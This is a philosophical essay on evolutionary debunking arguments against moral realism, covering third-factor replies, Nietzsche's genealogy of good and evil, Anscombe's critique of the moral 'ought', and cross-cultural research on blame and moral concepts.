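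Skarsaune argues, without asserting P, that the realist is safe whether or not P is true. If P is true, evolution has pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth. If P is false, many ordinary beliefs are false too, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that a root canal is better with an anaesthetic than without. Realists would then have to admit that many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false, but they would be right to do so.

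The harmony covers only the values that selection gave us through pleasure and pain. Skarsaune accepts that selection may have distorted others, but thinks its influence on them is weaker, since people manage to reject them. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse than one's own group. He admits that this part of his case is less conclusive and depends partly on how much error a realist will accept.

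Street answers realists who appeal to pain by arguing that its badness depends partly on the sufferer's inclination to end it. Skarsaune replies that Street treats several different states of mind as one: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Pain may well require dislike, but it cannot require beliefs about reasons or badness, since animals without concepts can be in pain. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel, however, never claimed that the badness of pain is independent of whether the sufferer dislikes it. Skarsaune takes realists to claim only that it is independent of what anyone believes about value, so that a man in agony who judges his pain not to be bad is usually mistaken. This seems a fair account of most realists' view of pain.

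Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, evolution gave human beings certain cognitive faculties, and having these faculties is enough to have rights. Anyone who can believe that there are rights must have these faculties, so anyone who believes they have rights is correct. The match between belief and truth is closer than in Enoch's or Skarsaune's version, where it holds only for the most part.

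But Wielenberg has to assume both that there are rights and that they depend on these faculties. He cites wide agreement that faculties and rights are connected, but as Moral Apologetics points out, a determined sceptic can treat the belief in rights as part of the illusion. The explanation also covers very little of what people believe about rights. It leaves open which rights people have and whether babies and dogs have any.

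### Whether the replies assume the beliefs under attack

The belief that survival is good is the kind of belief Street worries about, so a realist who relies on it seems to be using a belief from a suspect source to show that the source is sound. Mähringer (2023) makes this complaint about Enoch in *Reason monolithism*. He says that once Enoch has decided that whatever serves survival counts as normative truth, it is easy to explain why our attitudes correlate with that truth. Street made much the same complaint about a reply by David Copp.

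Some critics call the mistake bootstrapping. In an example by the epistemologist Jonathan Vogel, a driver believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no idea whether it works. Each time it reads "full," she concludes both that the tank is full and that the gauge is right this time. After enough of these readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she has learned nothing about its reliability, since she would have reached the same conclusion if it had been stuck. Likewise, the critics say, anyone who uses her evolved values to judge what evolution led her to value will conclude that evolution led her to value the right things.

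Realists can reply that we defend perception in the same way. We think our eyes evolved to be reliable partly because ancestors who failed to see predators were less likely to survive. But we know about predators and eyes only because people have looked at them, and we cannot test all our senses without relying on at least one of them. If this circularity does not discredit the biology of vision, it is unclear why a similar one should discredit Enoch's argument.

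According to Katzke, who defends evolutionary debunking, Katia Vavova holds in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that Street and the realists really disagree about whether one may use "obvious" evaluative truths to correct evolution's influence on the rest of our evaluative beliefs. If realists may use them, they can admit that what is adaptive sometimes differs from what is right, and work out where.

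The comparison with perception shows that a belief can be respectable even if we can defend it only by relying on others of the same kind. Anyone who demands a defence of ethics that uses no ethical beliefs should explain why she doesn't demand the same of other subjects. But ethics also differs from perception in two important ways.

- Our senses can catch one another out. A straight stick looks bent in water, but it feels straight, and someone who misjudges the edge of a cliff finds out very quickly. Moral beliefs can conflict too, and someone who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs may decide that selection misled her about outsiders. But nothing happens to people who are wrong about the value of survival that would show them their mistake. A community that was wrong about it could go on confirming its opinion forever.
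- Predators are part of the explanation of why people believe in predators. If there had been none, we would need a different explanation. The goodness of survival plays no such part in explaining why people value survival, since the biological story would be the same if survival were worthless.

Mathematics may be a better comparison than perception, since numbers do not cause beliefs either. But Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that mathematical beliefs are easier to explain, because the physical world our ancestors had to deal with seems to have a mathematical structure. It is harder to think of a moral structure they had to deal with in the same way.

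A realist who is working out whether her view has the sceptical consequence Street describes is entitled to use the rest of what she believes, including that pain is bad, so Skarsaune's argument can show her that the consequence doesn't follow. But an argument that assumes pain or death is bad can't help someone who has begun to doubt it. She is in much the same position as the driver with the gauge. Skarsaune concludes only that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had, and he accepts that realists run a greater risk of error than antirealists do.

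### Realism without tracking

T. M. Scanlon defends a form of realism that is supposed to need no connection between our minds and independent values, not even through a third factor. Mähringer calls it "relaxed" realism. According to Scanlon, reasons are just ordinary facts. The fact that an edge is sharp is a reason for you not to touch it, and the situation involves only the edge, your hand and their physical properties. The fact is a reason because it stands in a certain relation to you, which Scanlon writes as R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), meaning that the fact *p* is a reason for person *x* in circumstances *c* to take the action or attitude *a*. Whether this relation holds may depend on what the person is like, but not on anyone's opinion about whether it holds.

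Scanlon thinks different areas of thought have their own standards of truth. We learn about mountains by observing them, and about reasons by thinking carefully about them. So he thinks nobody has to explain how reasons affect our minds, any more than they have to say where in the universe reasons are. Claims about reasons still have to be consistent with the facts in other areas, so if there are no witches, for example, nobody has a reason to burn them.

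Mähringer accepts that this avoids Street's version of the dilemma, but thinks that Scanlon faces another. Suppose that Joe's nature makes him happy when he devotes himself to marriage, family and religion, and unhappy when he does not. A traditionalist who knows everything about Joe's biology and psychology will say that Joe has reason to live that way. A transhumanist, who thinks people should overcome their inherited nature, may know the same facts and say that Joe has reason to change. Mähringer argues that these facts do not settle who is right, because the two have different ways of responding to them.

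Mähringer argues that Scanlon can still say there is a single truth about Joe's reasons only if he assumes that reason is the same ability wherever it occurs, so that any creature on any planet that had fully developed it could see what Joe has reason to do. She calls this assumption reason monolithism. She does not claim to refute it, but thinks it fits badly with the approach of most scientists who study minds, who treat reasoning as a set of abilities for getting by in an environment that could have evolved in many different forms. So the relaxed realist has to choose between reason monolithism and scepticism about whether humans have the right kind of reason. Without the assumption, Scanlon can say only that we discover reasons, and do not make them up, from within our own way of reasoning, which Mähringer calls "perspectival mind-independence".

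Part of this argument is open to doubt. Even if evolution could produce many kinds of reasoning, one kind might get reasons right and the others get them wrong, just as some designs of pocket calculator might give wrong answers. A realist needs to believe that there is a single standard of correctness, but not that every sufficiently intelligent creature would meet it. The disagreement about Joe doesn't rule out such a standard, since the transhumanist may be mistaken. But the realist still has to say why she thinks human reasoning meets the standard, and Scanlon's theory doesn't explain this. Mähringer reports that Scanlon admits our moral beliefs can never be entirely safe.

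A more troubling possibility is that each species is right about a relation of its own. Creatures with a different way of reasoning might use their word for "reason" to refer to a different relation, R*. If they thought carefully, they might discover many truths about R*, and Scanlon's theory would seem to describe their discoveries as well as it describes ours.

### The same reply in the hive

This possibility also causes trouble for third-factor replies. Suppose Darwin's bees, like the foreigners in Eklund's Alternative, have a concept that plays the same role as our *good* but applies to different things. Their concept, good*, applies to whatever serves the colony. The bees could then defend their beliefs with the same argument Enoch uses to defend ours.

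| The human argument | The bee's argument |
|---|---|
| Selection led humans to value survival and what promotes it. | Selection led bees to value the colony's survival and what promotes it. |
| Survival is at least somewhat good. | The colony's survival is at least somewhat good*. |
| So human beliefs about what is good tend to be true. | So bees' beliefs about what is good* tend to be true. |

The bee's argument is at least as sound as ours. It relies on similar biology, and its evaluative premise seems as obvious to her as ours does to us. If we may rely on an evaluative belief that selection gave us, she may rely on hers too.

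Both conclusions can be true, in which case each species has mostly true beliefs and neither has to worry about Street's scepticism. But if killing the drones is good* and not good, bees who follow their concept must act differently from humans who follow theirs, and neither argument shows which concept to follow. A third-factor reply can explain why a species' beliefs fit the property that its own concept picks out. Any species whose concepts evolved alongside its instincts could give such an explanation, so our ability to give one is no evidence that ours is the concept to use.

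The same thing happens with rights. If the drones are clever enough to believe that they have rights, Wielenberg's argument implies that they do, and the workers presumably violate these rights by killing them. But the workers might have the concept of rights*, which belong only to those with the faculties needed to work for the colony. Any worker who believes that she has rights* is correct, for the same kind of reason that we are correct about our rights. The drones have no rights*, so killing them does not violate any.

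Mogensen (2014) criticises the usual debunking arguments, which rely on the fact that evolutionary explanations of our moral beliefs do not include moral facts, and argues instead that evolution can undermine those beliefs insofar as it shows that our moral outlook reflects arbitrary accidents of our ancestry. Third-factor replies answer the usual arguments by explaining how beliefs could match moral facts that did nothing to cause them. They do much less to answer the worry about arbitrariness, because the bees' beliefs match something too.

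A realist can fairly say that Enoch and the others were answering Street's question, which was how our beliefs could match the evaluative truths, and not whether bees ought to think in our terms. Showing that they ought to would take a further argument, perhaps that any concept that plays the role of *good* must refer to the same thing *good* does. If that is right, good* is just good, and the bees and humans contradict each other about the drones. But each species could still give a third-factor argument for its own belief, so at least one would be using such an argument to defend a false belief about killing drones.

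I think the realist's best answer is to look for a third factor that does not depend on the species, and Skarsaune's P is the most promising candidate. Suppose a bee sincerely says that the pain in her own wing is good* for her, although she hates it and does everything she can to stop it. We would start to doubt that good* plays the role for her that *good* plays for us. Perhaps any concept that plays this role for a creature that feels pain has to count that creature's own pain as usually bad for it, however the creature evolved. If so, humans share part of the concept *good* with every possible species that feels pain and has such a concept, and that part is not parochial.

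That would be a gain, but P covers only what is good or bad for the one who feels it. A woman and a worker bee who both accepted P would agree that the sting hurts the drone and is bad for him, but they could still disagree about whether that gives the worker any reason not to sting.

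## Nietzsche on the origin of good and evil

The woman and the worker bee disagree about the drone because their species have different histories. Friedrich Nietzsche, a German philosopher trained in Greek and Latin, thought that human beings have disagreed with one another almost as deeply. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), he argued that powerless people invented the concepts good and evil to condemn their rulers, who had an older pair, good and bad, with a different meaning. If he was right, the moral concepts most Europeans take for granted belong to one group within humanity, and other people have lived by rival concepts.

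### Good and bad, good and evil

Nietzsche begins by rejecting an explanation of morality he attributes to his former friend Paul Rée and the writers he calls "English psychologists". They thought that people first praised unselfish acts because the acts were useful to them. Later people forgot the reason but kept the habit, and unselfish acts came to seem good in themselves. Nietzsche replies that nobody could have forgotten the reason, because unselfish acts remained useful and people were reminded of this every day. This is a fair objection to Rée, but it does not affect evolutionary explanations like Street's, which do not require anyone to have known why a value was useful.

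In Nietzsche's own account, the first people to use the word "good" were the noble, powerful and high-ranking. They used it for themselves and their actions, in contrast to everything low and common, which they called "bad" almost as an afterthought. They were not thinking about usefulness, and unselfishness had no special place in their idea of goodness. They looked down on common people without hating them, and Nietzsche points out that many Greek words for the common man also meant "unhappy" or "pitiable".

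In some societies the highest caste were priests, who called themselves pure. Nietzsche thinks the word originally meant little more than that they washed and avoided certain foods. When priests and warriors competed for rank, the priests could not win by fighting, so their hatred had no outlet and grew. Nietzsche's main example is the Jews, whom he describes as a priestly people who took revenge on their conquerors by reversing the conquerors' values. Aristocrats had believed that the good were the noble, the powerful, the beautiful and the fortunate, and that the gods loved them. According to the reversed values, only the poor, the sick and the powerless are good, and God will damn the powerful. Christianity inherited these values and spread them. Nietzsche calls this reversal the slave revolt in morality, and thinks people no longer notice it because it succeeded.

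Nietzsche calls the psychology behind the revolt ressentiment, using the French word. A noble who suffers an injury reacts at once and then forgets it, while someone who cannot hit back broods and takes revenge in imagination. Nietzsche says ressentiment becomes creative when it produces values. The noble first calls himself good and only later arrives at the idea of the bad, whereas the man of ressentiment first calls his enemy evil and then decides that a good person must be someone unlike the enemy, such as himself.

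| | The nobles' concepts | The slaves' concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Which comes first | "Good", for themselves | "Evil", for their enemies |
| Which comes second | "Bad", for common people | "Good", for people unlike their enemies |
| Attitude to the other group | Contempt, sometimes with pity | Hatred and blame |

So the man the slaves call evil is the man the nobles call good. The two pairs of concepts also have different normative roles. Nietzsche imagines lambs who decide that birds of prey are evil. The birds enjoy eating the lambs but have nothing against them. Calling a person "bad" ranks him low without accusing him of anything, whereas calling him "evil" accuses him. This makes the nobles' concepts more foreign to us than those of Eklund's community, whose members use their "ought" to blame people, as we do.

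Nietzsche thinks that blaming the strong for their strength depends on a mistake. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did, although there is only the flash. In the same way, he says, people imagine that behind a strong man's actions there is a neutral self free to be weak. This allows them to blame the strong and take credit for their own weakness. Someone unable to take revenge can call himself forgiving, and someone who is afraid can call himself humble. If *evil* presupposes this kind of freedom, and nobody has it, then the concept is objectionable in Eklund's sense. But this argument would work equally well whatever the concept's origin. It depends on whether people have this freedom and whether blame requires it, and many philosophers deny that blame does.

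### Guilt and debt

In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche traces the concept of guilt to that of debt. German uses the same word, *Schuld*, for both. Carol Diethe, who translated the Cambridge edition, reports that in some sections only the context shows which one he means.

Nietzsche describes debtors who pledged their bodies, their wives or their freedom as security. If a debtor failed to pay, the creditor could hurt him, and the pleasure of doing so counted as repayment. Nietzsche thinks this is how people came to believe that suffering can make up for a wrong. In his account, the community later took the place of the creditor, and treated a lawbreaker as someone who had enjoyed its protection and broken his side of the bargain. He thinks the idea that a criminal deserves to suffer because he could have acted otherwise came much later, and that before then people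 punished as angry parents still punish their children.

Nietzsche's claim that moral obligation grew out of debt has some support in English, where "ought" was originally the past tense of "owe". But a debt is already an obligation to repay, so even if he has explained how one normative concept grew out of another, he has not explained how people came to have normative concepts in the first place. He also claims that buying and selling are older than any form of social organisation, which is hard to believe, because a pledge isn't worth much unless other people recognise the creditor's claim.

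### Why the origin does not settle the value

Nietzsche explicitly denies that shameful origins would discredit a morality. In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, which he added in the same year as the *Genealogy*, he criticises historians who expose a people's foolish opinions about their morality and think they have criticised the morality itself. A medicine can help a patient whatever he believes about medicine. Likewise, the discovery that a morality grew out of an error would have no bearing on its value.

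*Nietzsche's Pragmatic Genealogy of Justice* (Queloz 2017) quotes an 1885 notebook in which Nietzsche had made a similar point about concepts. The most useful concepts have survived, he wrote, "however wrong their origin may have been". In the preface to the *Genealogy*, he explains that he cared about the origin of morality only as a way to find out what morality is worth. He says we need to question the value of our values, which requires knowing the conditions in which they developed.

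Nietzsche's remarks about punishment make it harder to see how knowing the origin of *evil* would help us judge the concept. He complains that historians of law find some purpose for punishment, such as deterrence, and assume that people invented it for that reason. He thinks that why a thing arose and how it is eventually used are entirely separate, because those who gain power over a practice put it to new uses. People have punished to make an offender harmless, to compensate a victim, to frighten onlookers, to celebrate the defeat of an enemy and to limit revenge. Similarly, resentful people might have invented the concept of *evil*, and others might since have found better uses for it.

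Queloz points out that, for Nietzsche, new uses of a concept often obscure old ones without erasing them, so the history of *evil* might still be a clue to what the concept is used for now.

Nietzsche is just as unwilling to recommend values because they are useful. In a note at the end of the first essay, he says that we must always ask what a value is good for. Values that helped the greatest number to survive might do nothing to produce a stronger type of human being, and he thinks "English biologists" are naive to assume that survival matters more. So even if natural selection gave us our moral concepts because they helped our ancestors, he would not count this in their favour.

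### How the history might count against morality

Commentators disagree about how Nietzsche gets from his history to a criticism. Peter Kail takes the criticism to be about knowledge and argues, in a passage that Queloz quotes, that the mechanisms that produced our moral beliefs are "epistemically unreliable". Ressentiment looks like an unreliable way of forming beliefs, since someone who badly needs to believe that his enemy is damned will believe it regardless of the evidence.

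For this to work, ressentiment has to explain what people believe now, and most people today learned their morality from parents and teachers. Beliefs learned from others can inherit the faults of their source, but people have also had two thousand years to examine these. A more serious difficulty is that the nobles' beliefs are no better justified, since men who call themselves good because they feel superior are not a reliable source either. Nietzsche says that hatred distorts its object more than contempt does, but even if he is right, this concerns the two groups' beliefs about each other, not whether either was right about what is good. So Kail's version supports suspending judgement about both moralities, whereas Nietzsche wanted to rank them. It also leaves out the point about medicine, because a morality based on unjustified beliefs might still do people good.

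Brian Leiter, in *Nietzsche on Morality* (2002), holds that Nietzsche's real objection is to the effects of morality. People who could achieve something great will not do so if they believe that they should be selfless and that suffering should always be avoided. The origin of a morality matters because it is evidence of these effects. If a morality first appealed to people because it served the weak against the strong, it probably still serves the weak in this way. In his introduction to the Cambridge edition, Keith Ansell-Pearson also treats as central Nietzsche's fear that morality will prevent humanity from reaching its highest potential.

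Christopher Janaway, in *Beyond Selflessness* (2007), agrees that the issue is the value of morality, but he pays more attention to how Nietzsche writes. On his reading, the provocations in the *Genealogy* are meant to stir up the reader's feelings, so that she notices how much her moral judgements depend on them and where those feelings might have come from. This can succeed only if she recognises the feelings in herself.

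Leiter's reading requires a claim about psychology that is difficult to test. His examples of great people include Goethe and Beethoven, who grew up in Christian societies and still achieved a great deal. Perhaps they did not take Christian morality to heart, but if so, it is less dangerous than Nietzsche feared. The reading also requires a standard for deciding which effects are harmful. Someone who cares more about the many than about a few great individuals could agree with everything Nietzsche says about the effects of Christian morality and still find them acceptable. Leiter concedes that Nietzsche has no neutral standard to offer such a person.

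Queloz's idea that a concept can serve a concern we reject, as chastity did for the young woman in his example, avoids this problem because readers judge the concept by their own standards. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), he mostly discusses genealogies that defend concepts, but he notes that the same method can show that a concept serves a pernicious interest. Nietzsche's story fits this pattern well. He quotes the early Christian writer Tertullian, who looked forward to laughing as he watched the governors who had persecuted Christians burn. A Christian who thinks she ought to forgive her enemies should be disturbed to learn that her concept of evil serves a wish for revenge, whatever she thinks of Roman nobles. This seems the most promising way to read the first essay as an argument, since it needs neither a theory of moral knowledge nor a preference for great individuals.

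Nietzsche's account shows that the concept of *evil* is parochial only if two further claims are true. The first is that a wish for revenge keeps the concept in use today, and Nietzsche's remarks about punishment give a reason not to assume this. The second is that the concept serves no better concern, which his own story makes doubtful. He describes nobles who come home from murder, rape, arson and torture as cheerful as students after a prank. Their victims presumably wanted revenge, but they also wanted the attacks to stop, a concern hardly anyone would reject, and a concept that condemned the attackers could help with that. If *evil* is useful only to those whom stronger people can hurt, its point is limited to that group, but nearly everyone belongs to it at some time in their lives.

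### The evidence for the story

Nietzsche promised a history based on documents rather than on speculation like Rée's. Most of the evidence in the first essay comes from the history of words, and it is uneven. He is right that the German *schlecht*, which now means "bad", once meant "plain", and that it is related to *schlicht*, which still does. Similarly, the English word "villain" originally meant a peasant, and "noble" and "gentle" described a person's birth before they described character.

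Other examples are much weaker. The Latin *bonus* does have an older form, *duonus*, but Nietzsche was guessing when he connected it with war and translated it as "warrior". He also suggested a link between the German words for "good" and "godlike", but linguists now trace *gut* to a root to do with fitting or belonging together, and *Gott* to a different one. He connected the Latin *malus*, "bad", with a Greek word for "black", and inferred that it had referred to dark-haired people whom blond Aryans conquered. That inference is nineteenth-century racial theory and is no evidence about the concept of badness.

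The reliable examples show that several European languages turned words for social rank into words of praise and blame. They do not show that people had no other idea of goodness at the time. Most early texts come from the upper classes or from people who wrote for them, so we know much less about what farmers and slaves called good. The examples are also not evidence about societies without nobles, which we could learn about only by comparing cultures.

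There is much less evidence for the slave revolt. Tertullian's writing shows that at least one Christian enjoyed thinking about revenge, but he wrote around the year 200, too late to show why anyone first valued humility or care for the poor. Some evidence points the other way. In the eighteenth century BC, more than a thousand years before the events Nietzsche describes, King Hammurabi of Babylon declared that he had published his laws so that the strong would not wrong the weak, and to see justice done to widows and orphans. He may not have meant it, but he evidently expected people to admire a king for protecting the weak.

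Nietzsche also suggests that Israel nailed Jesus to the cross so that its enemies would adopt its values without suspecting anything. He offers no evidence for this, and it resembles the conspiracy theories of the antisemites he despised. In the second essay he lists antisemites among the people in whom ressentiment flourishes, but his account of the Jews still suited their purposes.

Nietzsche's explanations could perhaps be defended as models instead of history. Queloz reads an earlier work of Nietzsche's this way, as a simplified story about what the concept of justice is for, and thinks this explains why it hardly mentions historical events. But he acknowledges that the *Genealogy*, which seems to be about particular peoples, looks like poor history for someone with Nietzsche's training. As a model, the slave revolt shows how people who cannot defend themselves might come to need a concept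 of evil. It gives us no reason to think Europeans actually acquired theirs this way, and both Kail's and Leiter's readings require at least that to be true.

### Anscombe on the moral "ought"

In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe also traced a moral concept to Judaism and Christianity. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* she argued that philosophers should stop using the words "morally ought" if they could. Unlike Nietzsche, she was a Christian. She did not criticize the people who introduced the concept, but objected that most people who now use it have given up the beliefs that made sense of it.

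Anscombe did not object to the ordinary "ought". A machine ought to have oil because it will run badly without it, and Aristotle could similarly say that people ought to be just because they need justice to live well. But the moral "ought" sounds like a verdict. Someone who does what she morally ought not to do seems guilty, as if before a court, even if she has harmed no one, including herself. Anscombe thought this sense came from the belief that God has given human beings a law, which binds, permits or excuses them as a country's law does. She thought that Protestants had largely given up this conception at the Reformation but that the feeling of a verdict had survived, as if people still called one another criminals after abolishing and forgetting criminal law.

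If Anscombe is right, when a secular person says that lying is morally wrong, the word "wrong" has a powerful effect on people but no longer has a clear meaning, though the speaker is not making a mistake about lying. Anscombe recommended saying instead that an act is unjust, untruthful or unchaste, which replaces a thin concept with thick ones. Thin concepts had seemed the least local, but according to Anscombe the moral "ought" makes sense only to people who believe in a divine lawgiver.

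Charles Pigden gave the main reply in *Anscombe on "Ought"* (1988). He argued that even if the concept came from belief in a divine law, it could make sense without that belief, and that similar concepts are in any case older than Christianity. The second claim is hard to assess. Cicero, for example, wrote a book about duties in the first century BC, but he relied heavily on the Stoics, who, according to Anscombe, believed in a divine law.

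The first claim is more convincing. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept it after they had split atoms because they could still say plenty of other things about them. But a defender of the moral "ought" has to say what now gives it a meaning, as physicists could for "atom". Stephen Darwall offers one answer: moral obligations are what we are accountable to one another for. If a man breaks a promise, the person he made it to can complain, others can join her in blaming him, and he can apologise or offer an excuse. On this view, people can use the idea of a verdict without believing in a divine judge.

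Anscombe had already considered whether a society's norms could take the place of divine law, and dismissed the idea because a society can have terrible norms. Darwin's hive would presumably hold a worker accountable for sparing her brother, and she might accept the blame. Darwall can reply that the only demands that count are those that free and rational people have the authority to make of one another as equals. But then he has to show that this standard also applies to the bees, and a worker might not think that she and a drone are equals.

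## How far normative concepts vary between cultures

If Anscombe was right, the moral "ought" came from one religious tradition, and people elsewhere with the same biology did without it. Nietzsche thought something similar about *evil*. Neither had much evidence from outside Europe and the ancient Mediterranean. Psychologists and anthropologists have since collected a good deal of it, but more of it concerns which acts people condemn than the concepts they use to condemn them.

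### How norms spread without genes

Norms can change while people's genes stay the same. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution, start from the fact that people choose whom and what to copy. A boy who wants to become a good hunter might copy the best hunter in the camp. He can't tell which habits make the man successful, so he also copies his refusal to eat tortoise. Once most people avoid tortoise, children who copy the majority will avoid it too, and the custom can outlast any memory of the hunter. A neighboring group whose best hunter ate tortoise may never develop the custom.

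Groups also compete. A village whose norms lead people to share food and defend one another may grow at its neighbours' expense, or the neighbours may adopt its ways. Some researchers think this competition is why humans cooperate with strangers. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020), which describes a study of the idea, points out that people rely on firefighters, nurses and fellow passengers in an airport queue, whereas most animal societies are based on nepotism, which humans consider deviant.

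Some norms spread because powerful people impose them. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) considers the objection that a ruler can force a practice on a whole population, regardless of whom people would have chosen to copy. He relies on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who holds that coalitions of the majority controlled early human bands and deliberately made rules for the common good. Cofnas concludes that models based on individual learning are wrong about the origin of morality, though they may be right about other parts of culture. This may be too strong, because the children of people who obeyed a rule out of fear could still learn it in the ordinary way. The evidence about bands that lived hundreds of thousands of years ago is also indirect, and Cofnas thinks all naturalistic theories of morality are speculative.

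Culture is a second source of contingency. Two neighbouring peoples with the same inherited dispositions can end up with different norms, and a baby moved from one to the other will grow up with the norms of her new home.

Cofnas argues that genes constrain norms less than many people think. Dale's example of the kibbutz children relied on an inherited aversion to sex with the people one grew up with. Bernard Williams had pointed out that the incest taboo differs from this aversion because it forbids sex between siblings even if they grew up apart. The taboo also applies to everybody, while the aversion concerns only one's own behaviour. Cofnas concludes that natural selection for a kind of behaviour does not explain a norm that demands it. Dale's weaker claim, that inherited biases make some norms easier to adopt, may still be true. Cofnas accepts something similar, since he thinks norms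 that frustrate evolved impulses provoke resistance and are less stable.

### Blame and intention in ten societies

Cobbe thought any sensible onlooker would tell a woman who had accidentally caused her friend's death not to blame herself. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere judge this way. They interviewed 322 people in Los Angeles, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and eight small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers.

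Each participant heard four short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate and in others it was an accident, such as tripping or mistaking the bag for one's own. Other versions left out the intention and gave the character a motive for or against the act. Participants then said how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

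Across the ten societies, the odds of a harsher judgement were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated, ranging from about twenty times for theft to only one and a half times for the food taboo. The effect of intentions also varied widely between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, or among the Himba, herders in southern Africa. Whether someone had poisoned a well on purpose made little or no difference to the Hadza, the Himba or the Yasawans, even though people considered this the worst of the four acts.

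Judgments about excuses varied less. In further stories, a man hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket he needed to put out a fire, and people in every society, including those on Yasawa, judged him much less harshly. Insanity, however, was a good excuse in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. In another story, a man hit a weak person to toughen him up, believing that this was praiseworthy, and no society treated his belief as an excuse.

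The study bears on concepts as well as beliefs, because licensing blame is part of a concept's normative role. If one people's idea of wrongdoing includes accidents and another's does not, the two ideas have somewhat different normative roles. But everyone in the study seems to have had the idea that circumstances can excuse an act, so they may share a concept of blame and disagree about which excuses are good ones. Yasawa is also in a region where some societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons, so some participants may have been reluctant to discuss motives that they would privately have taken into account. The 322 participants heard four stories each, which gave only about sixteen responses for each society, type of wrong and level of intent.

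Barrett and colleagues conjecture that the Western emphasis on intentions may have developed in the last few thousand years, perhaps because large societies need judges who decide disputes by explicit standards of evidence. Joseph Henrich, who worked on the study, offers a more specific theory in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020). He argues that the medieval Church broke up Europe's clans by forbidding people to marry their relatives, and that people who then had to deal with strangers came to care more about individual character and intention. The acronym in his title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Henrich (2024) explains in *WEIRD* that it was coined in 2010 to warn researchers against generalising about humans from the populations they most often study. A sample with two Western societies can't show whether the Church was responsible for their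 habits of judgement, but it does show that Cobbe's onlooker may have been sensible by a local standard.

### Whether everyone has the idea of morality

English speakers distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of etiquette or custom. The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought young children everywhere do the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how he tested this. A researcher tells a child about someone who hits a classmate and someone who chews gum in class. If the child says an act is wrong, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or at another time. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong and that chewing gum would not. Turiel concluded that moral judgements are about harm, justice and rights.

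Richard Shweder and his colleagues put similar questions to Hindus living around an old temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and to Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it was morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also thought it was a serious moral wrong for a widow to eat fish several times a week, or for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Turiel replied that the Indians thought these acts did harm. They believed that the chicken would prevent the father's soul from reaching salvation, and that fish would arouse the widow and lead her to do something that would hurt her husband's spirit. If so, the two groups had the same concept of a moral wrong but different beliefs about what causes harm.

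Jonathan Haidt tried to exclude such beliefs by telling people stories, such as one about a family who ate their dog after a car had killed it, and asking whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a poor city in the north of Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. But social class made a much bigger difference than city, and poorer people were more likely to do so in all the cities he studied. So this variation does not line up neatly with culture.

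Turiel's test may also fail to identify moral judgements. Most of the studies that supported it used playground offences. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) and an earlier study by Daniel Kelly and others asked about adult wrongs such as wife-beating and slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers differed considerably from the pattern Turiel had found, though critics dispute the methods of both studies. Philosophers had already tried for decades to define a moral judgement without agreeing on a single condition. It is therefore hard to say what a culture would have to lack to be without the idea of morality.

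One approach is to look at words. Mongolian had no equivalent of "morality" before the Soviet period. It had *yos*, which covers rules, customs, etiquette and the proper way of doing things, and also *yostoi*, which means "must" or "ought". Early in the Soviet era, translators combined *yos* with a word for things that have been taught, and *yos surtakhuun* became the standard word for morality. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list acts that were either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite, *yos surtakhuungui*. He compared the second list with American and Chinese lists from an earlier study that used the same method. In each sample, people mentioned these four acts most often:

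| Americans: "immoral" (60 people) | Mongolians: *yos surtakhuungui* (49 people) | Chinese: *bu daode* (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, 82% | Disrespect, 33% | Being loud, 49% |
| Stealing, 78% | Lying, 16% | Littering, 47% |
| Cheating, 42% | Disturbing or burdening others, 16% | Spitting, 42% |
| Rape, 40% | Being uncultured, 14% | Cutting in line, 26% |

Only two Mongolians mentioned killing. Mongolians presumably disapprove of murder as much as Americans do, so the two groups seem to differ in their concepts without differing much in their beliefs. This is the opposite of Sidgwick's reading of the hive, in which bees and people share a principle but draw different conclusions from it. Berniūnas thinks the English word "moral" evokes a specifically Western model of good behaviour and the Mongolian term a specifically Mongolian one, in which people owe respect to their elders, guests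 and the spirits who own the land. A Mongolian friend told him that lying is also a form of disrespect.

But the task shows only what comes to mind first. People who list birds tend to think of sparrows before penguins, though they know penguins are birds. A Mongolian student might agree at once that murder is *yos surtakhuungui* and still not think of it, perhaps because it is too serious for a word that suggests good manners. The lists were short, about three items each, and came at the end of a longer questionnaire. The results are good evidence that the translation is poor, but weaker evidence that Mongolians lack the idea.

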